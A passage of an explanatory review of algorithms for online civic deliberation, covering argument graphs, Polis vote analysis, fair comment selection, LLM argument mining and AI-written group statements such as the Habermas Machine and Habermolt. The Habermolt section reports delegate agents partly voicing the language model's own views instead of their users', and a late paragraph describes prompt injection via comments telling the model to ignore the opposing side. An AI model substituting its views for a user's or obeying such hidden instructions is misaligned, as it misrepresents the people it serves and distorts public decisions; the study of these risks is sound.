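| Arguments read | Oldest first: apparent winners | Overlap | Most liked first: apparent winners | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
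| 1 | *a* | 0 | *a* | 0 |
| 2 | *a*, *b* | 0 | *a*, *b* | 0 |
| 3 | *a*, *b*, *e* | 0.20 | *c* | 0.33 |
| 4 | *c*, *e* | 0.67 | *c*, *d* | 0.67 |
| 5 | *c*, *d*, *e* | 1 | *c*, *d*, *e* | 1 |

Someone who reads only the three oldest arguments thinks the case for free entrance is unopposed, although *a* and *b* both lose in the full debate.

The researchers applied this test to 4,365 discussion trees, which had at least ten claims each and 29 on average. After five claims, the median overlap was 0.15 for readers who read the oldest claims first regardless of thread. Among readers who finished each thread before starting another, it was 0.19 for those who read the oldest claims first and 0.20 for those who read the most liked first.

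Much of the gap in these figures reflects how little the imaginary reader has read. In a 29-claim debate without attacks, every claim wins, yet the overlap after five claims is only 5/29, or 0.17. A better measure is how far the overlap lags behind the share of the debate read. Averaged over a whole debate, the median lag was 0.11, 0.07 and 0.05 for the three orders. Readers tend to see a claim before its refutation, and sorting by likes reduces this problem slightly.

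The result also depends on how strictly the method treats support. In the park example, *a* loses because *c* refutes one reason for it, even though free entrance could have other benefits. Boschi and colleagues, who use the same method, concede that it treats a supporting argument almost as a logically necessary condition for the argument it supports. Thieyre and colleagues object that supporters can also have no effect, and that a single new argument can abruptly change which others win.

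They therefore repeated the study on 2,959 Kialo debates with formulas that give each argument a strength, including DF-QuAD and the quadratic energy model. They focused on the main proposition and its direct replies, about nine arguments per debate. The best reading order covered all the direct replies first, alternating between the highest-rated pros and cons, and then moved to the next level. It gave a fairly accurate picture after about a third of the arguments.

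Reading the oldest arguments first did badly, partly because it gave an unbalanced selection. In one comparison, after readers had seen 11–12% of a debate, 62% of the arguments added by this order were pros, compared with 54% for the best order. Thieyre and colleagues suspect that people who start debates add arguments for their own side first.

Finishing one thread at a time worked best when every argument had equal importance, as Young and colleagues had already found. A city that wants to know whether a proposal holds up should probably show the main points on both sides first, while someone checking a particular objection should follow its thread.

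Both studies simulate readers and treat the model's result on the full debate as correct. Thieyre and colleagues give claims without votes a starting strength of 0.5. At least half the claims have no votes, so their "correct" strength does not depend on votes on the claim itself. Reading a third of a debate would also mean reading about 19 claims in their median debate but nearly 1,200 in the largest.

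### How Polis fills the gaps

Platforms can avoid some of these problems by analysing votes without an argument graph. Polis starts with a table that has a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Grossi describes three steps:

1. Replace every missing vote with the average vote on that statement.
2. Treat each row as a point in a space with one dimension per statement, and project the points onto a flat map. The method, principal component analysis, chooses the plane that minimises the total squared distance between the points and their projections.
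3. Divide the participants into a fixed number of groups, keeping the total squared distance from people to the centre of their group as small as possible.

In the example with ten votes, the first step records all 990 silent participants as approving. Everyone then has the same entry for that statement, so the statement has no effect on the map. In Taiwan, a participant who voted on ten statements would have had 187 of her 197 entries filled in. Any two such participants would have had identical entries for at least 177 statements, whatever they thought about them.

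Grossi calls this way of filling gaps crude and also objects on democratic grounds that it attributes opinions to people who never expressed them. More accurate predictions, such as those on the commercial platform Remesh, would not answer that objection. He adds that principal component analysis was not designed for yes-or-no data, and asks whether minimising squared distances is a good goal for a democratic debate.

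The grouping step can represent small minorities poorly. Suppose 100 people are at position 0 on a line, 100 are at 4 and two are at 10, and the platform wants two groups. The total squared distance between people and the centre of their group is smallest if the two people at 10 join those at 4. The centre of that group is at about 4.1, close to 100 of its members but far from the other two. Grossi recommends looking at clustering methods designed to be fairer, but someone still has to decide what fairness means here.

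### Choosing a representative handful

Polis also lists the comments with the most support among those who saw them. Halpern and colleagues point out that this can exclude large minorities. If 51% of participants agree with one set of comments and 49% with another, only the first set appears on the list. They suggest treating the selection of comments as a committee election, with comments as the candidates.

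The two common scores are the harmonic score and the coverage score. Under the harmonic score, a participant contributes 1 for the first selected comment she approves, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on. (The Harmonic rule for choosing viewpoints used the same fractions to weight voters instead of comments.) Under the coverage score, she contributes 1 if she approves at least one selected comment and 0 otherwise. In *Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots*, Lindeboom, Grossi and colleagues (2025) favour coverage because it includes more people and gives a broader view of opinion.

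The table shows the scores for 100 participants in two groups when a platform selects two comments. Each group approves all its own comments and none of the other group's.

| Group sizes | Score | Both from the larger group | One from each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 and 49 | Harmonic | 76.5 | 100 |
| 51 and 49 | Coverage | 51 | 100 |
| 90 and 10 | Harmonic | 135 | 100 |
| 90 and 10 | Coverage | 90 | 100 |

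Both scores give each group one of the two places when the groups are nearly equal in size. With a 90–10 split, the harmonic score gives both places to the majority, while coverage gives one to the minority. Coverage is better for discovering what people think but, as with viewpoints, a council also needs to see how many people are in each group.

Finding the best selection is NP-hard for both scores, but a greedy method like the one for viewpoints works well for coverage. Each step adds the comment that covers the most new people. If the best selection has *k* comments, adding at least one of them would close at least 1/*k* of the remaining gap to the best score, so the greedy choice closes at least that much. After *k* steps, the gap is at most (1 − 1/*k*)^*k* of the best score, which is always below 37%. The method therefore reaches at least 63% of the best possible coverage, and no fast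 method can guarantee a larger share unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

Missing votes make it harder to choose a fair set of comments, because the choice depends on which comments the same people approve. Suppose half of all participants approve only comment 1, the other half approve only comments 2 and 3, and nobody approves the other 194. A fair choice of two comments must include comment 1. But the first three comments each have 50% approval, and only votes from people who voted on at least two of them can show that comments 2 and 3 have the same supporters.

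A platform that decides in advance which comments each participant sees would have to cover a large share of the 19,306 possible pairs of comments. This may be feasible, since a participant who votes on ten comments covers 45 pairs. For larger selections, however, Halpern and colleagues proved that the number of participants needed can grow with at least the eleventh power of the number of comments. Doubling the number of comments would then multiply the number of participants needed by about 2,000.

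Their solution lets earlier votes determine which comments later participants see. Once the three popular comments stand out, the platform can show all three to the same people. For a selection of fixed size, the number of participants needed grows only slightly faster than the number of comments. On real data from Polis and Reddit, their method found approximately fair selections even though each person voted on only a small fraction of the comments.

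Lindeboom and colleagues proved a similar result for coverage. They also found that if people sometimes give the wrong answer, perhaps because they are tired of voting, a platform may need about as many votes to guarantee 63% of the best coverage as if everybody voted on everything. Their tests on Polis data went much better than this worst case, even when votes were both incomplete and inaccurate.

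When a system uses earlier votes to choose which comments to show, an organised group that arrives early could keep its opponents' comments from reaching later participants. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that no voter can influence what others see if the selection plan is fixed in advance.

### What is lost without links

These selection methods treat a comment and its refutation as unrelated. A platform could display a popular claim that the ticket money pays for park maintenance and leave out the reply that the city has already replaced that money. Counting votes can't correct this, because most people who liked the claim may never have seen the reply.

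Votes alone also don't show people's reasons. One resident may oppose free entrance because the park would be too crowded, and another because the city would lose money. Both vote against it, but a booking system would satisfy only the first. Grossi therefore argues that the text of a debate contains useful information about people's reasons that the table of votes leaves out.

On the other hand, leaving out the links limits the effect of missing votes. On Polis, having few votes on a statement makes only that statement's approval rate uncertain, while in an argument graph, having few votes on an objection also makes the strength of everything above it uncertain. A platform could get some of the benefits of both approaches by showing an argument and its strongest reply to the same randomly chosen people. This would measure how many still accept the argument after reading the reply, without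 requiring anyone to read the whole debate.

### Influence on decisions

Halpern and colleagues report that vTaiwan, a government-commissioned online process based on Polis, involved thousands of ordinary citizens and led to new rules for ride-sharing and financial technology. This is good evidence that a government can use such a process to shape policy, but it doesn't show how much the method of combining votes contributed.

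More recently, De Liddo and colleagues held five online workshops for a European research project with 35 people who organise debates in campaign groups and other civic organisations. The organisers said they struggled to include under-represented groups, explain how a debate had reached its result and show what effect it had on policy. They also needed systems that could handle several languages and work with their existing tools. The workshops recorded organisers' experiences, so they don't show how often debates change decisions, but they suggest that a better formula would leave some of the main problems unsolved.

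Grossi also cites a 2025 review by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre of the online part of the Conference on the Future of Europe, an EU-wide consultation. One of the review's six main lessons was that organisers need reliable tools for finding the most important contributions and the points of agreement and disagreement. He is surprised that official reviews like this one don't discuss which algorithms should be used for this.

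The choice matters because officials can't read everything either. Six officials could manage the 265 proposals that Reykjavík collected in 2025. Reading Barcelona's 10,860 proposals at two minutes each would take one person about nine weeks of full-time work, not counting the comments. If a city uses software to choose what its officials read or to write them a summary, it should at least tell them how many people saw each comment as well as how many approved of it.

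## Can language models build the debate graph or write the conclusion?

Language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text, can help build a debate graph or write a conclusion without one. Both abilities are useful because every graph-based method needs somebody to identify the arguments and the links between them. Bernreiter and colleagues drew the attacks by hand for eight comments on electoral reform, but doing that for thousands would be impractical for most cities.

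### From text to graph

Argument mining is the automatic extraction of arguments and their links from text. Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues (2026), in *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification*, divide it into three steps of increasing difficulty:

1. Separate the passages that contain arguments from those that don't.
2. Classify each passage, for example as a claim or as a premise, which is a reason for a claim.
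3. Decide whether one passage supports another, attacks it or has nothing to do with it.

The third step produces the graph by identifying links and labelling them, two tasks that Baba and Chudziak (2026) distinguish in *From Argument Components to Graphs*. Most pairs of passages have no link, so even a low error rate can add many false ones. A debate with 200 comments has 19,900 pairs. If 199 of those are linked and a program reports a false link for 1% of the others, it adds 197 false links.

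Attacks are especially rare. In Baba and Chudziak's test on student essays, only 42 of 2,407 pairs were attacks. Their best method, in which language models debated only the pairs they were unsure about, scored 0.43 for attacks on a scale where 1 is perfect. Making the models debate every pair lowered the score to 0.38.

Models have done better on parliamentary debates. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (Cunningham, Cross and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 481 pairs of arguments from the European Parliament. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly labelled 74% of them as "attack", "support" or "neither". The human coders agreed with one another on 76.6%, so there was little room for improvement. A much smaller model that other researchers had trained for this kind of task scored only 21%.

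Pietroń and colleagues tested language models on an easier task, deciding whether an argument was for or against a given thesis. They report that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was 78.0% and 91.9% accurate on two large collections of arguments, though the collection with the higher score offered only those two answers. The models still struggled with implied criticism, and rewording the instructions could change their answers.

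These results are encouraging for platforms with threaded comments, where a reply's position identifies the likely link and the model only has to label it. For example, Decidim recorded the reply about Park Güell as neutral, and a model could have suggested whether it was an attack. Statements on Polis are independent, so a program would also have to find the links.

### Finding links in real discussions

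Bhargava, Tonelli and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Structure Prediction in Online Conversations*, tested the whole process on three kinds of discussion. The programs received the raw text and had to find the argumentative passages and the links between them. In the table, precision is the share of the program's findings that match the human annotations, and recall is the share of the human annotations that the program found. The figures are for the setup with the highest precision on links.

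| Discussion | Passages: precision | Passages: recall | Links: precision | Links: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC *Question Time* | 51% | 64% | 44% | 22% |
| Reddit, on US presidential debates | 65% | 65% | 41% | 17% |
| Players solving a mystery together | 34% | 43% | 27% | 8% |

For every 100 links the annotators drew on Reddit, the program found 17 and added roughly 24 wrong ones. Once it had paired the right passages, it labelled supports almost perfectly and attacks fairly well, so the main difficulty was deciding which passages belonged together. It mostly linked neighbouring passages, although about a quarter of the Reddit links spanned at least three sentences. The discussions were also short, averaging a few hundred words.

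Missing links can reverse a verdict. If the program finds the objection that ticket money pays for a park's maintenance but misses the reply that the city has replaced that money, the verdict will go against free entrance because of an objection that somebody has answered. If the program's recall is 17% and its errors are independent, it would find both links about 3% of the time.

A 2025 model came close to the level of human agreement when labelling given pairs, so Grossi's May 2026 claim that argument mining has no robust solution is too pessimistic about that task. The results from September support his claim for the whole process, but they come from models with 12 to 14 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and older, smaller systems, all run on a single graphics card. The leading models of late 2026 are far more capable and may find many more of the links. Some ambiguity would remain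 even for a model that made no mistakes, since the people who coded the parliamentary debates disagreed on almost a quarter of the pairs.

### Who checks the graph?

Developers often use a second language model to check the first one's graph. Bąba and Chudziak (2026) tested this in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, using 112 short texts whose graphs people had drawn. They inserted errors into the graphs, such as cycles and links to arguments that didn't exist. Given three attempts, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash caught at least 96% of each type of error at least once. However, it also objected to 11 of the 112 correct graphs, and it changed its verdict on 6.2% of the 112 when given the same graph again.

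An ordinary program can find all these errors in about a millisecond, without false alarms, while the model took almost three seconds. Bąba and Chudziak therefore recommend using ordinary programs for every check they can handle, and models only for questions such as whether the graph matches the text. They would also use the graph to calculate which arguments are accepted, and flag the graph if the main claim is not. This check makes sense for an essay, whose author is defending the main claim, but in a public debate the main claim may be a proposal that should be rejected.

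BCause, a discussion platform from the Open University, gives the final check to a person. It turns the transcript of a meeting into an argument map, which participants can then continue online. De Liddo and colleagues describe three steps:

1. A language model trained for the task finds the issues, the positions people take on them, and the arguments for and against each position.
2. A curator reviews this structure and corrects it.
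3. The curator confirms where the new contributions belong in the existing online discussion.

BCause can also group similar arguments and draft a policy recommendation from each group, with links back to the passages in the transcript. De Liddo and colleagues developed these features for a series of citizens' dialogues across Europe, but they don't report how often the model is right or how much curators have to correct. Making these corrections may be hard. In the *Question Time* test, the program missed 78 of every 100 links and added about 28 wrong ones. A curator can spot a wrong link by looking at the map, but has to know the whole discussion to notice a missing one.

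The people who wrote the arguments may be better placed to correct the graph. *Guided Sensemaking* (Bhatia, Parent and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system in which a model draws a graph of a participant's text as she writes. She can revise the text until the graph shows what she means, and a second model then merges it into the group's graph. The researchers have yet to evaluate the design. It would help most with links within one person's contribution, since she may not have read the comments that the second model links to hers.

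### Choosing arguments by a public rule

Even an accurate graph can be too large to read, so somebody has to choose which arguments each voter sees. Syed, Zanker and Silaghi (2026), in *Rules Before Oracles*, argue that in a binding vote this choice must follow a published rule that anyone can recompute from public data. Their rule ranks an argument without interpreting its text, using the endorsements it has received and those that reach it through a single link. Each link marks one argument as rebutting or reinforcing another, and voters can change how much each type counts.

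The researchers tested the rule in about 17,000 simulated polls. They mainly measured coverage, the share of all reasons raised so far that appear in a voter's selection. The rule's coverage was 0.035 below an upper limit for any selection method, including methods that use a language model. This suggests that a city would lose little coverage by insisting on a public rule.

The rule's own advantage is less clear, because a random selection covered just as many reasons when every simulated participant gave real ones. The rule did better when some submissions contained no reasons, and it placed a wider range of reasons near the top. Groups that flooded the debate with arguments making the same point reduced its coverage from 0.81 to 0.34. Adjusting for the number of authors limited the drop to 0.44. The tests included no human voters, so it is unknown whether people would use the settings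 or make better decisions.

Syed and colleagues don't exclude language models altogether. A model could label the reasons in an argument when somebody submits it, so that the author can dispute the label before voters see the argument. The rule for selecting arguments would still not depend on a model.

### Writing a group statement

The best-known system for skipping the graph is the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler and colleagues (2024) describe it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. It works in rounds:

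1. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question.
2. A language model drafts several statements for the whole group.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule called the Schulze method selects a winner.
4. The members criticise the winning statement, and the system uses their criticisms to write and select a revised one.

The Schulze method can pick a winner when majorities contradict one another. Suppose nine people rank three drafts. A beats B by 7–2, B beats C by 6–3, and C beats A by 5–4, so every draft loses to another. The method counts chains of wins as well as direct wins, and a chain's strength is the number of votes for the winner in its narrowest win. A's chain to C through B has a strength of 6, while C's direct win over A has a strength of 5. A's direct win over B has a strength of 7, while B's chain to A through C has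 a strength of 5, so A wins overall.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. Participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time, and rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased. The lead is modest, and the human mediators were other participants, so the result doesn't show the machine is better than a professional mediator.

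"Generative Social Choice" (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2024) combines a language model with a rule for fair representation to produce several statements instead of one. With 100 participants and five statements, each statement should represent 20 people. Using predictions of how each person would rate a statement, the model looks for one that everyone in some group of 20 would rate as highly as possible. The process assigns the statement to those 20 people, removes them and repeats the search with everybody else.

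If the model's answers were perfect, this would guarantee a form of the justified representation that Bernreiter and colleagues wanted for viewpoints. No 20 people could all give another statement a certain rating while each rated their assigned statement lower. In a pilot about how chatbots should adapt to their users, 93 of 100 participants felt that the five statements represented them "mostly" or "perfectly".

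### Letting agents deliberate

Both systems still require people to write an opinion for every debate. Habermolt, a public website, lets an AI agent do this for them. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agent interviews its user, stores what it learns and regularly looks for debates to join. In each debate it writes an opinion for the user and can propose a group statement. All the agents rank the proposed statements, and the Schulze method selects the winner.

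Debates have no fixed end, so new statements can arrive after an agent has submitted its ranking. Until the agent returns, the site places each new statement in the middle of that ranking. A new statement that no agent has considered can therefore beat one that most agents rank near the bottom.

The site had collected 2,404 opinions from 159 agents in 140 debates when the researchers studied it. Opinions that agents wrote from memory were more alike than those that followed an interview on the topic (average similarity 0.745 versus 0.649). In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same phrase. Only 33 opinions followed an interview, but the pattern suggests that the agents were partly expressing the language model's views instead of their users'. Users could correct their agents' opinions, but only 8 of 91 had done so.

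Agents can still learn something about individual preferences. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) tested this with data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Models trained on people's earlier choices predicted their policy preferences more accurately than a baseline that assumed people always side with their preferred candidate's programme. Beating that baseline is a low standard for an agent that debates on somebody's behalf.

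Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a group statement on ten of the site's debates. Two language models, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, judged the statements. They estimated how often each participant's profile favoured a statement over a single model's standard summary, and rated from 1 to 5 how easily a policymaker could act on the statement.

| Method | Preferred to standard summary: OpenAI judge | Anthropic judge | Ease of acting on it: OpenAI judge | Anthropic judge |
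|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habermolt's rankings | 62% | 93% | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Single model, told to be specific | 26% | 87% | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Standard summary | 50% | 50% | 1.8 | 1.4 |

Low and colleagues conclude that a statement can be representative or practical but is unlikely to be both. This is plausible, since naming a deadline or a budget gives people more to disagree with. But the evidence depends heavily on the judge. One judge rated the specific statement poorly on representation, while the other rated it nearly as high as Habermolt's. To settle this, the researchers would need to ask the users themselves.

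### Ease of use and minority views

Group statements are much easier to use than graphs. A participant writes in her own words and then reads a paragraph, though with Habermolt she may do neither. With a graph, somebody has to break her comment into separate arguments and link them to everyone else's, and she has to understand the graph to correct it.

A single paragraph can leave out minority views, however. Tessler and colleagues found that successful statements included dissenting opinions while still reflecting the majority view, but the Schulze method doesn't guarantee that the winning statement will include them. If 90 of 100 people rank a statement first, it wins, however the other ten rank it. Generative social choice protects groups of 20 when it selects five statements for 100 people, but a group of ten has no such guarantee. A graph can keep an objection that only one person raised,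 if the program or the curator finds it.

Cunningham and colleagues used graphs to measure what ordinary summaries leave out. They had two Claude models summarise two parliamentary debates, then calculated the strength of each proposed provision twice, from the arguments in the debate and from those in the summary. A summary passed for a provision if both strengths were on the same side of 0.5, which happened for only 19% to 53% of provisions. For one provision, the strength rose from 0.47 in the debate to 0.89 in the smaller model's summary, which kept three supporting arguments and only one objection.

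The test exaggerates some differences. The larger model's summary gave the same provision a strength of 0.54, which also counts as a failure even though the change is small. The smaller model also built the graphs for the comparison, and it had labelled only 68% of the test pairs correctly. Still, the summaries of the second debate omitted many objections and made disputed provisions look popular, which is a serious fault in a document for a city council.

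### The transparency objection

Grossi argues that people should be able to replicate the process behind a democratic decision. He thinks this isn't feasible for a language model, whose calculations can involve trillions of parameters, and that a process nobody can replicate cannot be justified to the people it affects. He would therefore often choose a simpler algorithm even if it gave worse results, except where legitimacy matters less, as in frequent, low-stakes decisions.

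Syed and colleagues make no such exception for binding decisions. They accept that the Habermas Machine can find more common ground than a human mediator, but compare it to an accurate vote count that nobody can audit.

Repeating a model's calculation may be easier than Grossi suggests. Bhargava and colleagues used publicly available models with fixed settings so that the same text would give the same output. A city could do this too, and publish the model, the instructions and the participants' opinions. But a resident who repeated the calculation would only get the same statement again, without learning why it left out her objection.

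Another reply is that nobody can replicate a human mediator's thinking either. Participants can read and reject a machine's statement, just as they can a mediator's. This weakens the comparison with a vote count, because a voter can't tell from the total whether the count was correct. However, participants who see only the final statement may accept it because it is reasonable, without knowing that another possible draft would have suited more of them.

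Graphs have a similar problem if a language model finds the links, since nobody can fully explain its choices. Their advantage is that a resident can point to one wrong link, and the city can correct it and recalculate the verdict with the same formula. The results in *GRASP* also support using a model to find the links and a formula to calculate the verdict. Models identified which counterpoint answered which point in human-written debates much better than chance, but their rankings were unstable when they ranked the arguments directly.

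Both approaches are also vulnerable to prompt injection, a new kind of manipulation in which somebody hides instructions to the language model in an ordinary comment, for example to ignore the opposing side. Gudiño-Rosero found that the success of such attacks on group statements depended on how opinion was divided and on the attacker's rhetoric. A model that builds a graph can be attacked through the same comments, but a false link is easier to find than a slight change of emphasis in a paragraph.

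The Habermas Machine could become more transparent if participants ranked all the drafts themselves instead of relying on a model's predictions. The city could then publish the drafts and the anonymous rankings, and anyone could check the winner with the Schulze method. A model would still write the drafts, so participants would also need the right to add their own.
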